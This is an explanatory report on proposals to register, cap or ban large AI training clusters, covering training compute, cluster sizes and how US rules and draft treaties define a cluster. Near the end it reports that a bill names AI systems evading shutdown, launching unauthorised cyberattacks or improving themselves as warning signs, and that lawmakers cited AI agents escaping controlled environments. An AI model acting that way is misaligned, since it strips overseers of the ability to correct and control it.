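# Banning large AI training clusters, and how much slower training on scattered computers would be

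## Why the largest AI models are trained in large clusters

An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and a procedure that uses them to turn an input into an output. Training is the process that sets the parameters. Developers train the most capable models on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised processors (AI chips), which are usually in one data centre or a few neighbouring buildings and exchange data over very fast links. Chips joined in this way form a cluster. Some researchers and legislators want governments to register large clusters, cap their size or ban them. Whether a cap would slow developers down depends on how well they could do the same training on many small groups of chips scattered across a region or the whole internet.

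### What happens in a training run

A model starts with random parameters. The developer feeds it text cut into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the model predicts each next token. For every parameter, the training software then works out which small change would have made the predictions better. These changes together form the gradient. The software applies them, which counts as one update, and moves on to the next batch of text. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, learned from 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of 63 million, and that makes about 235,000 updates one after another, by the count in Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). (Epoch AI is a research institute that estimates the computing power behind AI from company accounts, permits and satellite images.)

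This first phase, on a very large body of data, is called pretraining. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model generates many attempts at a task such as a mathematics problem. A program scores the attempts against each other, and an update to the model makes the better ones more likely. Inference means running a finished model to answer requests, without updating it.

The phases of training differ in how closely the chips have to work together. In reinforcement learning, generating the model's attempts is a form of inference, and the chips that do it can use a copy of the model that is a few updates old, often two to five according to Epoch AI. Pretraining usually requires every chip to use the current copy, so it is harder to spread across scattered computers.

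### How long a run takes

The size of a training run is measured in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. For each token it processes, a model does about two of these per parameter (a multiplication and an addition), and computing the gradient takes about four more. The total is therefore roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters that the start-up Prime Intellect trained on a trillion tokens, took about 6e22 FLOP (a 6 followed by 22 zeros). Larger models also need more text to make good use of their size. Under the widely used Chinchilla scaling law, the best amount is about 20 tokens per parameter, so a model with ten times the parameters needs ten times the text and about a hundred times the FLOP.

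The largest runs are far bigger than INTELLECT-1. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a hypothetical run of 5e28 FLOP as a hundred times larger than that of Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI). This puts Grok 4 at about 5e26 FLOP. How long a run of that size lasts follows from a simple relation:

**training time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × speed per chip × utilisation)**

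Speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Nvidia's H100, the most common AI chip of 2023 and 2024, has a maximum speed of about 1e15 FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers. Utilisation is the share of that maximum that goes into useful training arithmetic; the rest is lost to waiting for data and other overheads. At 50% utilisation, one H100 would take 1e12 seconds, or close to 32,000 years, to complete a run of 5e26 FLOP. The table shows the same work divided among more chips.

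| H100 chips | Time with 16-bit numbers | Time with 8-bit numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 16 (two ordinary servers) | about 2,000 years | about 1,000 years |
| 1,000 | 32 years | 16 years |
| 16,000 | 2 years | 1 year |
| 100,000 | 116 days | 58 days |

The last column uses a rule of thumb from Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) that halving the number of bits roughly doubles a chip's speed. Common formats have already shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4, so little of that gain remains. The 50% assumption is somewhat generous. Epoch AI assumes 30% in its own calculations, which would lengthen the 116 days to about 193.

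Clusters have grown mainly because developers need to finish training within months. Training runs rarely last more than six months, according to Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, because hardware and methods go out of date and no company wants to release an obsolete model. To finish 5e26 FLOP within six months at 16-bit precision and 50% utilisation, a developer needs about 63,000 H100s. In 2017 the first Transformer, the design behind today's language models, took 8 chips and 12 hours to train. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took around 16,000 chips and about two months. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020.

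### Why the chips must exchange data

The formula treats a hundred thousand chips as one chip that is a hundred thousand times faster. The chips approach that speed only if they can share results quickly, and much of the engineering effort in a large data centre goes into the links between them (the interconnect).

The simplest way to divide the work is data parallelism, in which each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and processes its own part of the batch. Each group computes a slightly different gradient, and the groups have to average these before each update, or their copies of the model would drift apart. A gradient has one number for every parameter, so DeepSeek-V3's gradient takes up about 2.7 terabytes at 32 bits per number. Each group has to send and receive that much data at every update.

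The time each exchange takes depends on bandwidth, the amount of data a link carries per second. A typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits per second. Epoch AI calculates that at that rate one exchange would take eight days and all 235,000 updates would take 5,000 years. An office connection of 10 gigabits per second would need a little over an hour per exchange. The network ports on a rack of 72 recent Nvidia chips have a combined bandwidth of 28.8 terabits per second, and at full speed they would move the same data in about a second and a half. The calculation assumes that the machines share everything at every update. Some methods let them share much less, and much less often, but somewhat reduce the quality of the result.

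Traffic is heavier still inside a cluster, because the largest models do not fit in one chip's memory and developers have to split the model as well as the data. Some chips may handle the model's early layers and pass their output to others that handle the later ones (pipeline parallelism). If a model is built from many specialised sub-networks, called experts, developers can put these on different chips, but every token then has to travel to the chips with the right experts and back. Tensor parallelism is the most demanding method, because several chips share a single matrix multiplication and must exchange results after every one or two of them. Developers do this only over special short-range links such as Nvidia's NVLink. In practice they combine the methods. The training run for Falcon-180B used 4,096 chips, with 64 copies of the model, each split into 8 stages, and 8 chips sharing the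 work of each stage.

Even with the best interconnect, moving data becomes a bottleneck in large enough training runs. In Epoch AI's model of three-month runs on the hardware of the time, moving data began to take longer than arithmetic at about 2e28 FLOP, some 40 times the compute used to train Grok 4. Beyond that point, extra chips spend more and more of their time idle, waiting for data.

Bandwidth aside, a single large site is also simpler to build and run. Long-distance links add points of failure and complicate scheduling, and each site needs its own permits. A company with everything in one place can also use any training method, including those that require too much communication for a scattered network. For these reasons, Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single large campuses wherever they can get enough electricity, and to spread out when they cannot.

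### How large today's clusters are

AI chips differ widely in speed, so estimates of the total use a common unit, the H100-equivalent. A chip's value in this unit is its maximum speed on 8-bit numbers divided by that of an H100, so one of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as about 2.3. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calls the unit an imperfect proxy, because real performance can fall short of the specification.

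In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated the world's stock of AI chips at 15.7 million H100-equivalents. Its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025, and that about 16 million of these were running, assuming chips start running three months after they are sold. The stock roughly tripled during 2025, and Epoch AI expected similar growth in 2026.

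The largest sites have grown at least as fast. In August 2024 the largest was a Google site with about 80,000 H100-equivalents, and by May 2026 it was Meta's Prometheus, with about 760,000. On Epoch AI's trend line, the size of the largest site doubles every seven months. According to Epoch AI, the largest known site as of November 2026 is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, with an estimated 1.5 million H100-equivalents. No other site is likely to be much larger before the second half of 2027.

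Such sites draw as much electricity as a city. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts a campus that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, first. Its computing hardware can draw about 1,037 megawatts, while San Diego uses about 800 on average. The ranking lists Colossus 2 at only 946 megawatts, but that figure is probably out of date. In August, Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) listed the same figure alongside 1.1 million H100-equivalents, and at that ratio 1.5 million would need nearly 1,300 megawatts. All these numbers are estimates, and Epoch AI expects about four in five of its power figures to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth.

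The largest sites each hold a small share of the world's AI chips. In December 2025, Epoch AI put the largest at about 300,000 H100-equivalents, less than 2% of the total. Its later table lists New Carlisle at 470,000 by the end of that month, which would be about 3% of the chips then running. Colossus 2 now equals about 7% of all chips sold through 2025. Its share of the present stock must be smaller, and would be about 3% if the stock has kept growing as it did in 2025. Together, the large sites that Epoch AI tracks held about 26% of the world's AI computing capacity in March 2026. The rest was in smaller data centres or in places that Epoch AI had not identified.

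A data centre is also not the same as a cluster. One site may run many unrelated jobs at once, and a single training run may span several campuses, though this is still uncommon. The figures for sites therefore give only a rough idea of how many chips train together.

### Why large clusters attract regulators

A government that wants to control who trains the most capable models can watch large data centres more easily than software, data or researchers, which are easy to copy or move. A gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, and outsiders can find it in satellite images and permit records. Colossus 2 had cost an estimated $35.8 billion by August 2026, so only a handful of organisations can attempt anything similar. Ownership of the chips is also concentrated, with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle holding 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according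 to Epoch AI.

The supply chain is even more concentrated further upstream. A single company, TSMC, makes nearly all leading AI chips, mostly in Taiwan. It depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds, and most of the fast memory comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. The United States already uses these bottlenecks to restrict exports of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but smugglers get around the controls. Epoch AI estimates that they had brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Even the low end is about as much computing power as the largest site in the world had in mid-2025.

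All this makes large clusters convenient to regulate, but it does not show that regulating them would work. Whether governments can forbid large clusters depends on legal definitions, enforcement and whether rival countries would cooperate. How much a developer would lose by using many small clusters instead is a separate question, and mostly an engineering one. Even a perfectly enforceable ban could achieve little if the same chips could do the same work almost as fast from a hundred separate buildings.

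Scattering the chips can lengthen training through two terms in the formula. Utilisation falls when chips sit idle waiting for data from far away. The total FLOP rises when machines share less data to reduce that waiting, because each operation then improves the model less. The efficiency factor measures this second loss. It is the compute a single cluster would need for a given result, divided by the compute the split run uses. If utilisation stays the same and the factor is 0.5, the run that took 116 days on 100,000 chips in one cluster takes 232 days on the same number of scattered chips, and getting back to 116 days would take another 100,000 chips. At a factor of 0.05, the scattered run takes more than six years, and getting back to 116 days would take two million chips in total, more than the largest data centre in the world holds today.

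## What counts as one large cluster in law

A government can limit training runs or the machines that carry them out. A run threshold applies to the total FLOP used to train one model. A cluster threshold applies to the computing power or memory of one set of connected chips, whatever they are used for. The AI laws now in force in Europe and California use run thresholds. The cluster thresholds that officials and researchers have drafted range from 16 to about 100,000 H100s.

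### Limits on a training run

The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53, a 2025 law, impose duties on developers who train models above a compute threshold, but neither forbids a training run because of its size. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 1e25 FLOP poses a "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. SB 53's threshold is 1e26 FLOP. Developers above it must publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents to the state. Those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish how they manage catastrophic risks.

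Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose much lower limits in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of AI more capable than humans. Their draft treaty would ban training runs above 1e24 FLOP, a five-hundredth of Grok 4's estimated total. Runs between 1e22 and 1e24 FLOP, such as INTELLECT-1 at 6e22 FLOP, would need approval and monitoring.

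Outsiders can hardly check a run threshold by itself. The developer's own records show how many operations went into one model, but satellite images and electricity meters show at most how many chips a site has and how heavily they are used. In 116 days, 100,000 H100s could complete either one run of 5e26 FLOP or fifty unrelated runs of 1e25 FLOP, and the two would look much the same from outside. At the lower thresholds, a large company could also pay for a run without outsiders noticing. Harned's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* cites an estimate by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark that a run of 1e25 FLOP costs $7 million to $10 million.

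Developers can also stay below a run threshold by dividing the work between models. In distillation, a large "teacher" model helps train a smaller "student". Harned describes a company that trains a teacher with more than 1e25 FLOP, never offers it in the EU, and sells only a student trained with less compute. This may not succeed, because the AI Act also lets the Commission classify a model on other grounds, such as its benchmark results.

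Scher and colleagues therefore want to verify their run limits by tracking chips. Under their proposal, nobody could keep more than 16 H100s or their equivalent, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. At 16-bit precision and 50% utilisation, 16 H100s would take about four years to reach 1e24 FLOP, where the ban begins, but only two weeks to reach the lower threshold of 1e22. The cluster limit thus supports the ban well but does little to enforce the lower threshold, where inspectors would depend more on owners asking for approval or on informers.

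### Four definitions of a cluster

A rule that sets a size threshold for clusters must also define which chips to count together. The main attempts to do so so far are a US executive order of 2023, the reporting rule that the Commerce Department proposed a year later to carry it out, MIRI's treaty, and a US export rule of November 2026.

| | Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Commerce proposal (2024) | MIRI treaty, with 2026 amendment | US export rule (2026) |
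|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 1e20 operations per second | More than 1e20 operations per second | More than 16 H100-equivalents, or more than 1,280 GB of accelerator memory | More than 12 million TPP |
| Link speed | Over 100 Gbit/s | Over 300 Gbit/s | Over 25 Gbit/s in total, or any speed if the chips work together | No minimum |
| Location | One data centre | No single-site condition | Anywhere | One data centre or several linked ones, outside the US |
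| Purpose | Capacity for training AI | Capacity for training AI | Any | Any except recommender systems |
| Owner or user | Whoever acquires, develops or possesses the cluster | US companies and residents | Anyone | Users with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or certain other countries |
| Duty | Report to the government | Report every quarter | Register and accept monitoring | Obtain an export licence |

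President Biden's Executive Order 14110 called for companies to report the location and computing power of their large clusters. It counted machines as one cluster only if they were in a single data centre and connected, directly or through other machines, by links of more than 100 gigabits per second. Harned points out that the order also used this definition in a provision on models that could help with cyberattacks, where the threshold of 1e26 FLOP applied only to training runs inside such a cluster. A developer who split a run across two data centres would have escaped that provision, even if the total compute was the same.

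The Commerce Department's proposal of September 2024 dropped the single-site condition and raised the link speed to 300 gigabits per second. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed the same month, also omitted the condition but kept the speed at 100. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, before the Commerce Department finalized its rule, so neither has legal force today.

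MIRI's term for a large cluster is "covered chip cluster". Chips count as part of the same cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their machines add up to more than 25 gigabits per second, or if someone has networked them to work on one task. According to MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), the drafters wanted a speed that ordinary people would never exceed by accident. AI clusters use links faster than 25 gigabits per second, but almost no home or office outside a data centre has a connection that fast.

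The export rule, issued by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), took effect on 19 November 2026. Suppliers need a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre abroad if they know that it gives certain companies access to more than 12 million TPP. These companies have their headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the supplier counts only the computing power these companies can use, not the data centre's total. A German site with 100,000 H100s would therefore exceed the limit if Chinese customers could use 800 of them, but not if they could use only 700. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) treats a rise from below the limit to above it as a new transfer of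 the chips, for which the owner or operator needs a licence. A separate part of the rule requires a licence for advanced chips sent to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever their use, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States.

### Why MIRI added a memory limit

The 2025 text of MIRI's treaty already forbade unregistered training on scattered machines, because chips that work together count as one cluster at any link speed. But violations were hard to prove. An evader could hide thousands of chips in nodes of 16 H100-equivalents or fewer. A single node of that size was legal, so if inspectors found one, its owner could deny that it was part of anything larger.

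In April 2026 MIRI therefore added a second limit of 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory, which is what 16 H100s have. This reduces the number of chips allowed in an unregistered node if they have more memory relative to their speed than an H100. An H200 is as fast as an H100 but has 141 gigabytes instead of 80, so the number allowed falls from 16 to 9. The larger version of Nvidia's older A100 also has 80 gigabytes but is about a third as fast as an H100. The speed limit alone would allow 50 of these in a node, with 4,000 gigabytes in total, but the memory limit allows only 16.

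A node with enough memory to hold a whole model does not have to pass the model's intermediate results to other nodes over a slow connection. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so 4,000 gigabytes are enough for a model with 250 billion parameters and 1,280 gigabytes for one with 80 billion.

MIRI estimates that the amendment nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and forces an evader to use five times as many nodes. Both figures are rough because they come from a simulator that extrapolates from published experiments to distributed runs larger than anyone has attempted. Increases in both are plausible, because an evader using smaller nodes has to rent, supply and hide more sites.

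### The same limits in H100s

The definitions use three units of speed. The table converts each threshold to the equivalent number of H100s or Nvidia's newer B200s, using the TPP values in National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). TPP is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second times the bit length of the numbers. Where a threshold doesn't specify the precision, the table gives a figure for each precision.

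| Definition | Limit in its own unit | H100s | B200s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order and Commerce proposal, at 16-bit | 1e20 operations per second | about 101,000 | about 44,000 |
| Executive order and Commerce proposal, at 8-bit | 1e20 operations per second | about 51,000 | about 22,000 |
| US export rule | 12 million TPP | about 758 | about 333 |
| MIRI treaty (speed limit only) | 253,440 TPP | 16 | 7 |

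The executive order counted "integer or floating-point operations" per second but did not specify their precision. The largest site in the world in August 2024 was Google's, with about 80,000 H100-equivalents. It could do about 1.6e20 operations per second at 8-bit precision, which was above the order's threshold, and roughly half that at 16-bit, which was below it.

If a law does not specify the precision, its threshold also becomes stricter over time as chips gain shorter, faster number formats. A B200 can calculate with 4-bit numbers, and at that precision about 11,000 of them reach 1e20 operations per second. A threshold can also be ambiguous about sparsity, a technique in which the chip skips some of the zeros in a calculation. Manufacturers often advertise the speed with sparsity, which is twice as high. The Commerce proposal asked for speed without sparsity but did not specify the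 precision.

TPP largely avoids the problem because it multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each number it processes. When halving the bits doubles the speed, TPP stays the same. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800 with either 8-bit or 16-bit numbers. MIRI's definition gives its limit both in TPP and in operations per second, and the two figures are equivalent for 16-bit numbers.

The conversions also show how widely the limits differ. The executive order would have covered only the few largest clusters of its time. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, calls the export rule's limit a very small cluster's worth of compute. An ordinary server with eight B200s, at 288,000 TPP, exceeds MIRI's limit.

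### How the definitions handle hard cases

The next table applies the definitions to five arrangements that developers have chosen or might choose. It assumes that the chips, counted together, exceed the size limit. For the export rule, it also assumes that the chips are outside the United States and used by a Chinese company.

| Arrangement | Executive order | Commerce proposal | MIRI treaty | US export rule |
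|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two buildings on one campus | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Yes, if they act as one |
| Two distant sites joined by fibre | No | Probably | Yes | Yes, if they act as one |
| Many small nodes on ordinary internet | No | No | Yes, but hard to detect | Only if an operator pools them |
| Rentals below the limit from several cloud firms | No | No | Yes, at each large provider | Mostly no |
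| A large cluster that only does inference | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, except recommender systems |

Suppose a campus has two buildings, each with 60,000 H100s. The executive order did not define a data centre. The owner had to report the campus if it counted as one data centre, but not if each building counted separately, because each was below the threshold at 16-bit precision. The Commerce proposal counted all machines with fast enough links between them, so it did not depend on the definition of a data centre. The definition doesn't matter under MIRI's treaty either, since each building is already thousands of times over the limit.

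If the second building had been in another state and joined to the first by fibre, the executive order would clearly not have counted the two as one cluster. The Commerce proposal would probably still have applied, because the dedicated fibre between large AI sites can carry far more than 300 gigabits per second. A company could have objected that the proposal used the term "data center networking", which does not describe a line between cities.

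The export rule counts "linked data centers" together, with no minimum connection speed or maximum distance between them. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes these as separate sites with a physical or digital connection that makes them operate as a single pooled resource. In Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), linked sites share resources, balance workloads "and" replicate data as a unified whole. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) has "or" instead of "and". Two sites that train one model together share a workload but need not keep copies of the same data, so they are linked under Katten's wording, but a lawyer could argue that they are not under Morrison Foerster's.

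**Many small nodes on ordinary internet.** Neither the order nor the proposal covered these, because home and office connections are far too slow. MIRI's treaty does, through its clause on chips that work together. Its speed clause is less useful, because the threshold of 25 gigabits per second applies to the sum of all links between machines. About 420 home connections at 60 megabits per second each would reach it. Taken literally, the clause would count any few hundred online computers with AI chips as one cluster, even if their owners didn't know each other. This is very unlikely to be intended, and a final text would need to specify which links to add.

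Under the export rule, an operator who rented out a hundred small data centres as one service would probably have to count them together, because digital links are enough to make them count as one. A Chinese developer who placed its own servers in offices abroad would fit the rule poorly, since no data centre would be selling it access. An older US control already requires a licence for chips that go to companies headquartered in China, wherever the chips end up.

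The executive order required whoever possessed a cluster to report it, so a customer who only rented chips from several cloud firms did not have to report one. MIRI's treaty puts every provider with more than 16 H100-equivalents in one place under monitoring, so there is no need to add up a customer's rentals.

The export rule is weakest when a company splits its rentals among providers. A Chinese company that rents 700 H100s from each of five unconnected providers has access to 3,500, more than four times the limit, though no single provider exceeds it. If the company uses its own software to join the chips over the internet and train one model, it is unclear whether the data centres count as "linked". Even if they do, each provider sees only its own share, and the duty to get a licence depends on what the supplier knows. In US export law, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly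 probable.

Two other provisions narrow the gap. The rule counts indirect access and attributes it to the ultimate parent company, so a company can't avoid the rule by renting through several subsidiaries at the same provider. BIS also reads an older control as applying whenever a Chinese company uses more than half of a data centre's computing power, whatever the data centre's size. To avoid both, the company would have to use only a minority of the computing power in each data centre.

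Even one rental just below the limit can pass the EU's threshold for a training run within a year. At 16-bit precision and 50% utilisation, 700 H100s complete about 1.1e25 FLOP in that time.

Splitting purchases works less well than splitting rentals. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the US government published in January 2025 and never enforced, would have let each customer receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, so a buyer could have divided a large order among several front companies. Under the new rule, a supplier who knows that the data centre serves Chinese companies above the limit needs a licence to supply even one chip. MIRI's treaty is easier to evade through small purchases, because a buyer may legally keep lots of 16 H100s in different places as long as the lots do not work together.

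All four definitions include a cluster that only does inference. The executive order and the Commerce proposal measured a cluster's theoretical maximum computing capacity for training, so chips that could train a model counted even if they only answered requests. Under those two rules, the owner would have had to file a report. Under MIRI's treaty, the owner would have to accept monitoring, which would show inspectors that the cluster does no training. The treaty would also count chips with unrelated owners as one cluster. If three companies each keep a server with eight H100s in the same rented hall, the 24 chips are "physically co-located" and together exceed the limit.

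BIS deliberately includes inference in its rule, which targets computing power for "training or running" advanced models. ChinaTalk notes that the limit is low enough to catch large inference deployments. A Chinese bank that runs a customer-service chatbot on five of Nvidia's 72-chip racks in Frankfurt exceeds the limit, even though it trains nothing. The bank could rent five such racks in Virginia, because the rule covers only exports and transfers abroad, not chips that stay in the United States.

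The only exemption based on purpose is for commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest products and content for online shops and social media. This exemption could be large. DayOne, which runs the two biggest data centre sites in the Malaysian state of Johor, gets 69% of its revenue from a company with a short-video platform, which ChinaTalk takes to be ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. The same chips can be used to rank videos, which is exempt from the 12 million TPP limit, or to train a chatbot, which is not, so BIS would have to find out how they are being used.

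## How governments could cap clusters or forbid joining them

A legal definition of a cluster has no effect until a government attaches a duty or a ban to it. The mildest rule would make owners register large clusters. Stricter rules would require a licence, cap cluster size, move all large stocks of chips into monitored sites, or ban training runs above a set number of FLOP. Reporting duties and export licences already exist, but the caps and bans are still only in bills and draft treaties.

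### From registration to a ban on training

| Option | What it forbids | Who has to comply | Legal power in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | Running a large cluster without telling the government | Owners | Defense Production Act |
| Licensing | Building, supplying or using one without permission | Owners, suppliers or developers | Export control law for chips abroad, a new law at home |
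| Ceiling on size | Joining more than a set amount of computing power | Owners and operators | A new law, perhaps with compensation |
| Monitored sites | Keeping more than a small stock of chips anywhere else | Anyone with AI chips | A new law, with compulsory purchase where needed |
| Ban on large runs | Training a model with more than a set number of FLOP | Developers | A new law, with or without a treaty |

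An owner who registers a cluster may still use it for anything. Registration is also the easiest rule to impose and to undo. President Biden's 2023 order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry, and President Trump revoked the order with just a signature.

Under a licensing system, officials can refuse or withdraw permission, which is a stronger threat than a fine. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that went to a Senate committee in September 2025, would fine violators at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. A year of fines at that minimum would total $365 million, about 1% of the estimated cost of Colossus 2.

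A limit on cluster size is the simplest cap to state, but the main bills and draft treaties don't include one. One reason may be that the limit would have to be very low to prevent large runs. The next table shows how long different clusters need, at 16-bit precision and 50% utilisation, to reach 1e24 FLOP, where MIRI's treaty would ban a run, and 1e25 FLOP, where a bill in Congress would pause it.

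| Cluster | Time to 1e24 FLOP | Time to 1e25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 4 years | 40 years |
| 1,000 H100s | 23 days | 8 months |
| 100,000 H100s | 6 hours | 2.3 days |

A ceiling of 100,000 H100s per cluster would force SpaceXAI to divide Colossus 2 into 15 parts, but each part could still exceed 1e25 FLOP in under three days. The company could also build as many permitted clusters as it liked. A ceiling therefore slows training only to the extent that training across separate clusters is less efficient than training on one large cluster.

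### The MIRI agreement

The draft treaty that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 combines monitored sites with a ban on large training runs. The United States and China would lead a coalition open to all countries. They would be the first members of its Executive Council, which would take its main decisions by consensus. A technical body under a director-general would coordinate inspections and propose changes to the limits. If a delay would be dangerous, the director-general could change a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it.

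| Type of run | Rule |
|---|---|
| New model, under 1e22 FLOP | Free |
| New model, 1e22 to 1e24 FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
| New model, over 1e24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, over 1e23 FLOP | Banned |

For a run in the middle tier, the developer must hand over the training code, give officials supervised access to the data and estimate the total FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing. The drafters' commentary describes this tier as "reporting but not approval", which contradicts the article. The developer may use only techniques on an approved list, and the technical body can demand copies of the model and halt the run if the model shows worrying abilities. The technical body can also exempt activities it considers safe, such as work on self-driving cars or medicine, even above 1e24 FLOP.

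The ban would have covered DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3e24 FLOP to train. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 1e24 FLOP. These could stay in use, partly because many are free to download and nobody could recall them. The separate limit on further training is meant to stop developers from improving them much.

The drafters set the limits low because training methods keep improving. They cite an estimate that the FLOP needed for a given level of ability has fallen by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after two years a run of 1e24 FLOP would produce a model as capable as one that took 9e24 at the start. The treaty therefore also restricts research into more efficient training, better AI chips and alternatives to machine learning. This restriction is probably the most intrusive part of the treaty. Scher and colleagues say they dislike it but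 see no other way to keep a compute limit effective for more than a few years.

Members would have 120 days to find every stock of more than 16 H100-equivalents and bring it into a declared facility. Large data centres could stay in place and in private hands, with on-site monitoring. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a larger data centre and use them remotely. Every 90 days, each member would submit an updated register of its chips' locations and serial numbers. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice and the technical body's approval, and a broken chip would count as a working one until officials had certified its destruction. The US government could use eminent domain, its power to take private property for public use in return for compensation.

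Smaller clusters are harder to find. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find sites with 10,000 H100-equivalents, but they are unsure about sites with 1,000. They expect stocks below 100 could be quite difficult to find, but the treaty's limit is 16.

Inspectors would have continuous access to declared sites and could also make challenge inspections modelled on those of the Chemical Weapons Convention. If the technical body could not tell what a group of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch them off. The body could also require a mechanism that lets the Executive Council disable chips remotely.

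Countries outside the treaty would find it hard to buy AI chips or the machines that make them, because members would normally refuse to sell. They could still rent chips in member countries, under the same monitoring as everyone else. If a country tried to build superintelligence anyway, members could impose sanctions and visa bans, then disrupt the project in other ways. The treaty presumes that any unauthorised development above its limits is an attempt to build superintelligence. The drafters clearly have force in mind as a last resort, since they list being "easier to surveil and strike" in a crisis as an advantage of concentrated chips.

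### An earlier draft treaty

Two years earlier, Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, and the policy researcher Akash Wasil drafted a Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence. It has the same upper limit of 1e24 FLOP and a lower limit of 1e21, which a single H100 could reach in about three weeks. Developers between the two limits would have to show that they follow safety rules, such as security requirements, risk assessments and outside audits.

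The earlier draft is much stricter than MIRI's treaty on existing models. It forbids the "possession and use" of systems above the upper limit, as well as their development, with no exception for systems that already exist. Taken literally, this would outlaw the 50 to 100 models that MIRI's treaty leaves in service, including copies on private computers. But the draft's definition of FLOP is too lenient, because it counts only 32-bit operations, and developers now do most of their training with shorter numbers. MIRI's treaty covers this training by counting either the total number of operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

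Miotti and Wasil say far less about enforcement. Governments would report their own large concentrations of chips and negotiate later over inspections and an international agency. Nobody would have to move chips, and no small group of countries would have a veto. The treaty would take effect 60 days after a second country ratified it, and any member could leave with six months' notice. Two governments could start it quickly, but neither could verify that the other was complying. MIRI's draft is longer mainly because MIRI assumes that the United States and China will each suspect the other of hiding chips.

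### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause other advanced AI. The official summary gives no compute limit, but the House bill does. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the pause generally covers systems trained with at least 1e25 operations, and the head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust the figure every year. The 1e25 threshold equals the EU's and is ten times MIRI's limit.

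This threshold applies to training runs, so a company could own a cluster of any size. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy one that was not yet on the market. Models already released could apparently stay in service. The pause would last until the new department was fully staffed and had issued its safety rules, so its length would depend on how quickly Congress funded the department and the president appointed its head. A licensing system would then replace the pause. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, companies would need the government's authorisation to develop a covered model and its approval to deploy one.

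The permanent ban depends on what a system can do, however much compute went into it. Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* covers systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, and systems that could easily be modified to do so. A prosecutor could try to apply these words to AI far short of what most people would call superintelligence. The bill also bans systems that show certain warning signs. HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年* lists these as evading shutdown, carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks, helping to design weapons of mass destruction and improving themselves. Some current systems may already qualify. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reports that in September ten House members cited incidents in which AI agents had escaped from controlled environments.

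Company decision-makers who recklessly break the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and other employees could face a ten-year ban from the industry. The government could dissolve a company and confiscate its assets.

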